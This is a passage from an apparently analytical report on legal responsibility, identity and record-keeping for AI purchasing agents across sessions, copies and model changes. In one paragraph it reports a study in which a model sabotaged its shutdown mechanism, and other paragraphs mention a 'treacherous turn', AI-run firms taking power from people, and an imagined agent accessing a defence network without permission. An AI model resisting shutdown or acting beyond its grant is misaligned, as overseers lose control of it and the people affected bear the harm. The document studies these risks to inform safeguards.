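Marlow and Corvo can agree on their own terms more easily. One sentence would be enough: "Orders above £5,000 bind Marlow only when Ana Ruiz has confirmed them from her own address." Under Article 7 of the Model Law, a procedure agreed by the parties would determine whose action an order was. Firms may soon have standard wording to use. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute. The version of 28 May was a working draft that the institute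 had not approved.

On 1 October 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which aims to move liability towards AI companies. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking statute at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. An operator could be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer could face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

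Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, but it had not become law when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. The bill's prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is a separate bill with a similar name, introduced in July according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

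Dickinson Wright presents the Hawley–Murphy bill and the providers' terms as conflicting demands on businesses, which is fair when an agent hacks a system. If Marlow's agent broke into Corvo's server to find a cheaper gearbox, the bill could expose both Marlow and the developer to liability, and their contract could not remove criminal liability. But the bill as described does not cover an agent that spends too much, so the dispute over £7,200 would still depend on agency and contract law even if Congress passed the bill and Marlow moved to Ohio.

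### The records each side would need

A court can apply these rules only if somebody can show what happened. *Moffatt* illustrates how much this matters in small disputes. Moffatt had saved a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada did not give the tribunal information about how the chatbot worked, a copy of the contract terms the airline relied on, or evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. The tribunal concluded that evidence of a different fare would probably not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way before taxes and charges.

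The Legal Context Protocol is meant to create better evidence as an agent shops. According to PYMNTS, it records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent might choose a non-refundable fare, add insurance and split the trip into several charges, and the traveller may later have no record of which choices she approved. Some retailers, including Target, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

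In the gearbox case, the pause would have been more useful than the record. If Marlow had set the pause to apply above £5,000, Ana would have seen the quote on Monday and could have refused it. Without the pause, a perfect record of the agent accepting £7,200 would mainly help Corvo. Proof of what the agent agreed to doesn't show whether it had authority to agree, so both firms would need other documents to establish that.

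| Who has to show it | What they need to show | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Corvo | The agent accepted £7,200 | The quote and the reply, with evidence that the reply came from Marlow's system |
| Corvo | Marlow had presented the agent as its buyer | Ana's message about the agent, and earlier orders that Marlow paid for |
| Marlow | Corvo knew the limit before it accepted the order | The notice Ana sent, proof that it arrived, and any reply |
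| Marlow | The limit existed on Monday | The dated grant, kept where nobody can change it unnoticed |
| Corvo | Marlow chose to keep the gearbox | Delivery and payment records, and messages showing that Ana knew the price |
| Marlow, against its provider | The agent failed to follow its instructions | The exact instructions, the model version, and a log of its messages and tool use |

The last row is often the hardest to fill. UNCITRAL's guide mentions operation logs as information parties may have to disclose, but notes that an outside provider may hold them and have legal grounds to refuse to release them. Marlow should negotiate access to these logs before a dispute arises. It should also send the agent's outgoing e-mail through the purchasing service, because that service's order log currently contains nothing about the gearbox.

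What Ana and Ben do after she finds the invoice on Tuesday will be some of the most important evidence. If she wants to reject the order, she should tell Corvo that day that the agent had no authority to place it, ask how to return the gearbox, and stop the accounts software from paying automatically. Ben should also leave the gearbox in its crate.

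## Carrying authority and commitments across sessions, copies and models

On a Friday afternoon, Corvo offers Marlow its last two reconditioned motors at £1,900 each. Ben has gone home, so Marlow's agent writes, "Please hold them. You'll have our answer by noon on Monday." Corvo turns away another buyer. The session ends, and nobody has stored the conversation.

On Monday, a new instance starts, reads its instructions and the order log, and finds nothing about motors. When Corvo's agent asks for the answer at half past one, Marlow's agent replies that it has no record of the offer. The reply is true, but Corvo did not release Marlow from the promise, and nobody at Marlow decided to break it.

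### What carries the promise to Monday

There are five candidates for what made the promise on Friday and still owes the answer on Monday. The table shows what happens to each one when a new session starts, a second copy runs or another model replaces the first.

| Candidate | New session | Second copy | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | The promise ends with it | Two instances hold the promise and may answer differently | The promise ends |
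| The model | The promise survives | Every firm that uses the model shares the promise | The promise ends |
| The stored memory | The promise survives if someone saved it | Both copies contain it | The promise survives if the new model reads it |
| The deployed account | The promise survives | Both copies act under one name | The promise survives |
| Marlow | The promise survives | One company owes one answer | The promise survives |

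It makes little sense to say the model is bound by the promise, since Corvo's agent might run on the same model, which would then owe the answer to itself. The promise isn't the stored memory either, although that is what Monday's instance lacked. If the stored note were the promise, Marlow could escape any promise by deleting a file, and would have owed Corvo nothing here because there was no file.

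The account is better suited to carrying commitments, because Corvo knows its name and Marlow's software can attach open promises to it. But the account has no money of its own, and Marlow can close it in a minute.

Marlow passes all three tests, so it owes the answer. Because a company keeps information only through its staff and systems, Marlow needs a record attached to the account so that the next instance can give that answer.

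This works because Marlow is easy to find and able to pay. Some legal scholars think many AI agents will have no one like Marlow behind them, and that the law will have to deal with the agents themselves.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib imagine someone in 2030 letting an AI agent improve their home's slow internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection to that network.

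*Thin identity* would link each of those agents to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers. Good records alone are not enough, because anyone who might be liable for an agent has a reason to make that agent hard to trace. Marlow's logins and tokens already provide thin identity inside the firm.

*Thick identity* would divide the agents themselves into separate, lasting units, each with its own coherent goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law needs this because it will sometimes have to act on an AI system directly, for instance by taking its assets or its licence.

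They give two reasons thin identity may not be enough. The responsible person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. More importantly, even a careful and solvent person can't foresee everything an agent will do, and checking every step would cost more than the agent saves. They compare this to a murder by a Walmart employee. If the law could punish only Walmart, it couldn't deter the employee, who could most easily have prevented the crime.

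A penalty deters only if it falls on the right unit, which may be an individual or a group. The article illustrates this with identical twins, one of whom gets the blame for whatever either does. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, she has no reason to behave. But if each is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the innocent twin will confess to protect the guilty one, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Likewise, whether to treat several AI agents as one depends on whether they share goals.

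Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and some require physical continuity. That requirement is little help with AI, because one conversation may run on chips in several data centres. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib instead follow a tradition going back to John Locke, in which mental states belong to one thinker if they work together in the right way. Their version requires only that a group of systems behave as though it were pursuing a consistent set of goals, whether or not it is conscious.

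Finding such a group is still difficult. Two copies of a model may pursue different goals because they received different instructions. An agent may keep running while its owner gradually replaces its model, instructions and memories, which makes it unclear whether it is still the same agent. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers.

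Evidence about what models treat as themselves is limited. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held "the only copy of you". The article takes this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the models are old, and a dramatic sentence in a prompt can change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

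AI companies already have to make decisions that depend on whether an AI's goals belong to the model itself. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its retired models, partly because models might otherwise try to avoid being shut down. If the goals instead belong to one conversation or to a group of agents, saving the weights would not preserve what the system was trying to protect.

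### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Identifiable people would own it, but AI systems would run it.

Marlow's owners might put £20,000 into an A-corp for buying parts. The main agent would receive a private cryptographic key that lets it act for the A-corp, and it would issue more limited tokens to other agents. A public registry lists the A-corp's owners and keys, and could also list the limits on each key. Corvo could then see that an agent's £7,200 gearbox order exceeds its £5,000 spending limit.

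If an order did pass, the A-corp could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise only the A-corp and would treat anything signed with a valid key or token as the A-corp's act. Friday's promise about the motors would therefore bind the A-corp on Monday, even if Marlow had replaced every model in it over the weekend.

The A-corp provides thin identity because the registry names its owners. The argument that it also provides thick identity is more ambitious, because nobody would have to work out which AI systems share goals. It has five steps:

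1. An AI agent needs resources to pursue almost any goal, and without computing power it can't run at all.
2. A-corps are how AI agents hold and use those resources.
3. Anyone with full control of an A-corp can spend everything in it, so the AI that holds the key will share full control only with systems that it believes have the same goals.
4. An A-corp that misjudges this loses its money to the wrong system and eventually stops operating.
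5. The surviving A-corps behave like single agents with coherent goals, and they take care to avoid fines and damages because these would leave them with fewer resources.

Suppose one Claude instance has to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants to send the same user to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second only compare prices for cars to the airport. It could grant wider permissions later if the second proved cooperative. The article compares this to a founder who picks partners who share the same vision but hires stock clerks who only want their wages.

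The third step seems doubtful for an agent like Marlow's, because an instance that exists for twenty minutes to order filters has little reason to care how much money the A-corp will have next year. The fourth step can also harm suppliers such as Corvo, which may go unpaid when an A-corp runs out of money. Many A-corps could fail before only the well-organised ones remained.

The second step depends on the law. The article accepts that people would not adopt A-corps widely enough by choice. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and some traders prefer partners they can't identify. It therefore favours requiring AI agents to register before they take economically significant actions, and requiring businesses to check their credentials.

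### Objections to A-corps

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that a fine could influence an AI agent that doesn't fear it, as long as the agent can recognise that it will fail at its task without resources. This is their reply to the likely objection that agents are only software, and that fines work on people because people feel fear and loss. They think treating an agent as a decision-maker is the best way to predict what it will do, because an agent planning a poetry reading, for example, chooses a venue and a guest list that no human ever considered. They have also built an online simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties. However, responding to a penalty described in a prompt is easier than anticipating one during months of work.

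Another objection is that the owners, who would normally have limited liability, could put £100 into an A-corp, let it cause £1 million of damage and owe nothing more. According to the article, they would lose their investment, and courts can already make owners pay more if they underfund a company or use it for fraud. People would also remain liable for their own negligence. If these rules proved too weak, lawmakers could remove the limit on liability.

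The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and should be banned. Such companies might also register wherever the rules are loosest. To counter this, the A-corp article proposes making the requirements a condition of access to what these companies need, such as American markets and suppliers of computing power. It also argues that registration fees and minimum funding would discourage an AI from creating a separate A-corp for every task. Whether they would depends on the size of the fees, since software can fill in forms very cheaply.

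Fines seem least useful against two other dangers the article lists as objections. One is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop. The threat of losing its assets would not restrain it once it no longer needed them. The other is that AI-run companies could gradually take wealth and power from people. An A-corp that manages its resources well, as the proposal intends, would add to that danger.

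### Duties for people only

The opposing view is that the law doesn't need to count AI agents. *How to Count AIs* quotes the law professor Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when AI systems cause benefits or injuries. Riedl and Desai likewise want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy agents.

Blycha and colleagues take a middle position. Duties would stay with people and companies, but their proposed registry would list each copy separately, under the agent that created it. People could then tell the copies apart without deciding whether they share goals. If the responsible person withdrew the first agent's authority, every registered sub-agent below it would lose its authority too. Someone could still run an openly available model on unregistered hardware, but registered businesses could refuse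 to deal with it.

Balkin's view is enough for Marlow, because one solvent company owes Corvo an answer and a complaint to that company will reach Ana, who can change how the agent works. The argument for thick identity is stronger for an agent that runs for years on its own money after its owner has disappeared. Even an A-corp wouldn't have solved Monday's problem, because the new instance would still have had no information about the motors.

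### Moving an agent to a new model or server

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, describe what has to persist for an agent to continue under a new model. They divide it into three parts:

P = (I, M, B)

The agent has an identity record (I), such as "Marlow's purchasing agent"; a memory (M), which includes unfinished work and promises; and a "body" (B), which consists of its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the surrounding software, the server and the chat channel can all change.

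Each part has a version history. In a simple move, I and B stay at the same version, while M may grow but must continue from what was there before. If Marlow also wants to rewrite the agent's prompts, it has to approve that as a separate change. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the agent's behavior came from the new model or the new prompts.

A move must meet three other conditions. Only one running version may have authority to continue as the agent, so the old and new versions don't both place orders. The system must report any ability the new set-up lacks. The agent must keep its own identity rather than introduce itself by the name of its new model or server.

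For Marlow, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The old agent stops taking new work, and the system cancels its authority.
2. The system saves its identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks.
3. Software checks that the saved files are intact and that the new set-up can do the job.
4. Marlow connects the new model, server and accounts.
5. The new agent loads the saved state and starts a fresh session.
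6. After further checks, it receives authority and resumes the same tasks.

The system enforces the change of authority with a counter. If the old agent was number 8, its replacement might be number 9, and the purchasing service would reject anything that still came from number 8.

The agent can help with the checks, but people decide which version takes over unless they have deliberately delegated that choice. Zhao and Zhao point out that two copies can have identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, even though only one is the authorised successor. Marlow therefore can't choose between two copies by asking each whether it is the real purchasing agent.

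They built this design into an open-source system called Enoch and tested it in three ways. In the first test, they moved a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, earlier memory, code version and 22 old task numbers survived. The agent had no unfinished tasks during these moves, so the test doesn't show whether a promise like the one to Corvo would survive.

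The second test did move an unfinished task, from an agent that tidied four records on a laptop to a successor that added them up on a desktop. The third moved small arithmetic tasks from Codex to another AI system, Muse, and back. All five round trips worked on the first attempt, as did five comparison tasks that never left Codex. The researchers also killed one Muse process before it replied. A replacement finished the task once, and the system rejected a reply that carried the first attempt's number.

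These tests were small. An operator supervised the Muse study and had to rescue an earlier pilot. None of the tests interrupted an agent while it was doing something outside the system, such as placing an order. The tests also don't show that a new model will behave like the old one. The new model may load the promise to Corvo correctly and still handle it badly.

The counter stops an old copy only where the receiving service checks the number. If a stray copy still has a working password for Corvo's website, Corvo will accept its orders. Marlow's purchasing service reduces this risk by not giving the agent the password.

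### Which version of the record counts

Suppose Monday's instance does find a record, but there are two versions. One includes the agent's promise to give Corvo an answer. A background process saved the other a minute later from an older copy, so the newer file wrongly omits the promise.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this with a Continuity Kernel, which is ordinary, predictable software that controls which version of an agent's state is official. Models, tools and people can propose changes, but only the kernel can accept them.

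Each proposal has to name the exact version it would change. If the official record is at version 41, the instance that makes the promise proposes adding it to that version, and the kernel creates version 42. The background process also worked from version 41, so the kernel rejects its proposal as out of date. The process must read version 42, which includes the promise, before it tries again.

The kernel can commit a properly submitted proposal, reject it, quarantine it for inspection, or defer it because required evidence is unavailable. It checks permission against the rules in force before the change, so an agent can't raise its own limit to £10,000 and use the new limit to justify the same request.

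A successor can't appoint itself. When one agent takes over from another, the kernel first removes the old agent's right to make changes and then activates the named replacement. Neither agent can write to the record for a short time in between, which may delay an order, but a crash halfway through can't leave two agents in charge.

He and Yu tested the rules in a simplified computer model by trying every allowed sequence of up to seven steps. The test reached 2,808,230 different states and found no violations of the conditions it checked. This is much more thorough than a few live trials, but it tests only the logic. It would miss a fault that takes more than seven steps to appear, or a bug in a real database.

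The kernel also can't verify whether a record is true. If an instance falsely writes "Corvo has released Marlow" and the policy accepts that as evidence, the kernel will preserve the false record. It can't take back an e-mail the agent has already sent, either.

Zhao and Zhao's design specifies what to carry to a new system, and they suggest that a kernel like this one could control who has authority to continue.

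### Permissions that outlive their withdrawal

Good memory can also preserve permissions that should have ended. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that carry information between tasks. It warns that a stored credential can keep working long after the user meant it to expire, and that an old summary can override newer evidence.

Suppose Ana lets the agent order parts for a job in Leeds, then writes on Tuesday, "No more orders for Leeds." That night, the agent condenses the week's messages into a summary. The summary includes the permission, which came up in a dozen conversations, but omits Tuesday's message. On Wednesday, a new instance reads the summary and orders £2,000 of valves for the job.

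Ordinary memory tests may miss this. Ding and colleagues note that a summary can score well on overall recall even after losing the exact date or identifier that a later action needs. In this case, the summary might contain nineteen of the week's twenty facts but not the one needed.

One review that classified 435 works found more research on how agents store and retrieve information than on how they correct it, discard it or recover from errors. These counts don't show how often agents act on old permissions. Wei and colleagues provide some direct evidence from an office simulation, in which outdated notes led three models to carry out cancelled promises more often.

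Backups cause a similar problem. If Marlow's server fails on Thursday and Ana restores Monday's backup, the Leeds permission returns with everything else. The Continuity Kernel prevents this by treating the content of a backup and its permissions differently:

new state = selected parts of the backup + current values for everything else

new authority = current authority

Marlow would recover Monday's notes about pump sizes, and Tuesday's withdrawal would still apply.

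An agent can act on withdrawn permission even when every record is correct. It might check its permission at 4.50, Ana might withdraw it at 4.55, and the agent might place the order at 5.00. He and Yu credit Igor Santos-Grueiro (2026), who worked on checking authority at the moment of commitment, with exposing this gap between temporary authority and lasting effects. Their own kernel checks twice whether its information is current, the second time just before it accepts a change. If another system holds the list of withdrawals, the kernel can guarantee only that its copy is no older than a set limit, such as a minute.

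Marlow should therefore keep permissions out of the agent's memory. The purchasing service can look up Ana's current grant each time it places an order. It will then refuse Leeds orders even if the agent's summary still lists them as allowed. Ana should also tell Corvo if she withdraws the agent's authority completely, because Corvo may otherwise have good reason to keep accepting the agent's orders.

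### Two instances and one budget

Ana has also set a monthly budget of £20,000 for parts, and by the 24th Marlow has spent £15,000. Ben asks one instance for a valve set that costs £4,000. At the same moment, Ana asks another instance for £4,000 of filters.

| Time | Ben's instance | Ana's instance | Budget left in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | Reads that £5,000 is left | Reads that £5,000 is left | £5,000 |
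| 10.01 | Orders valves for £4,000 | Orders filters for £4,000 | £5,000 |
| 10.05 | Records its order | Records its order | −£3,000 |

Both instances read the ledger correctly and stayed within the £5,000 limit per order, but together they spent £8,000 when £5,000 was left. Corvo had no reason to doubt either order, so Marlow probably owes the full amount. Ten instances could have overspent by £35,000.

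Telling each instance to recheck the budget before ordering would make this rarer, but both could still check at 10.01 and order a second later. Marlow could instead give each instance half of the remaining money, £2,500. That would prevent overspending, but neither instance could buy a £4,000 item, even though the firm can afford one.

A shared ledger solves the problem if each instance has to reserve money before it orders. The ledger calculates

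available = budget − spent − reserved

and accepts a reservation only if it is no larger than the available amount. It has to check the amount and subtract the reservation in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

| Step | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £15,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Ben's instance reserves £4,000 | £15,000 | £4,000 | £1,000 |
| Ana's instance asks for £4,000 and the ledger refuses | £15,000 | £4,000 | £1,000 |
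| Corvo accepts the order for valves | £19,000 | £0 | £1,000 |

Ana's instance hasn't promised Corvo anything at this point. It can tell Ana that £1,000 is left, and she can wait until next month or raise the budget. The Continuity Kernel's version rule would have the same effect if Marlow applied it to the budget. Both instances would try to change version 41, and the slower one would have to read the new balance before trying again.

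The purchasing service should refuse any order without a reservation, because otherwise an instance that fails to make one could still spend the money. Each reservation also needs its own order number, so that an instance retrying after a lost connection doesn't reserve the money twice.

If Ben's instance crashes after reserving the £4,000, the ledger doesn't show whether it had already placed the order. If it hadn't, the money stays blocked for no reason. If it had, releasing the money would let another instance spend it again. The service has to ask Corvo whether it received that order number, and keep the money reserved until it gets an answer. Zhao and Zhao apply a similar rule to any action whose outcome is uncertain. Their system may repeat the action if the outside service can recognise duplicates, and otherwise stops rather than risk doing it twice.

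Copies can overcommit things other than money. If one instance promises that Ben will inspect a pump on Tuesday morning and another promises him to a different site at the same time, Marlow will have to break one of the promises. Each instance should reserve the time in Ben's calendar before it offers the visit. A ledger can't track some promises. If one instance tells Corvo that Marlow will buy seals only from Corvo, another may ask a rival for a quote an hour later without exceeding any limit. Marlow's grant already excludes long-term supply contracts, and it should exclude promises of exclusivity too.

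Blycha and colleagues would set spending ceilings for a whole group of copies as well as for each copy, and would not let an agent approve a request from a copy it created. Otherwise, an agent that needed a second opinion could start another instance and ask for one.

### A handover checklist

Sessions can end without warning, so Marlow's software should record each promise when the agent makes it. A new session then needs only items 3, 4 and 5 below. Marlow should go through the whole list when it changes the model or moves the agent to another server. An extra copy needs items 3, 4 and 7, and its own identity in the logs.

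1. Stop the old agent from taking new work. Let it finish what it is doing, or record exactly how far it got.
2. Save its identity record, its memory, its unfinished tasks and the version of its code and prompts.
3. Give the new instance the list of open promises, with the person to whom Marlow owes each one and the deadline. On Monday morning, the first line should have read "Answer Corvo about the two motors by noon".
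4. Look up current permissions at their source. Don't copy them from a summary or a backup.
5. Check the ledger for money and staff time that the old instance reserved. Ask Corvo about any order whose outcome is unknown.
6. Test a new model before it can buy anything. Give it some old cases, including one in which the wrong person cancels a promise, and compare its answers with what Marlow wants.
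7. Have Ana approve the successor or the copy by name. The agent must not approve its own replacement.
8. Cancel the old agent's tokens and passwords before the successor gets any, and confirm that the purchasing service now rejects its orders.
9. Tell Corvo if the agent's address or cryptographic key has changed, or if Marlow can no longer keep a promise.
10. If the new agent fails and Marlow wants the old one back, switch the new one off first. Then repeat the handover in the other direction, because the old agent knows nothing about what its successor promised.
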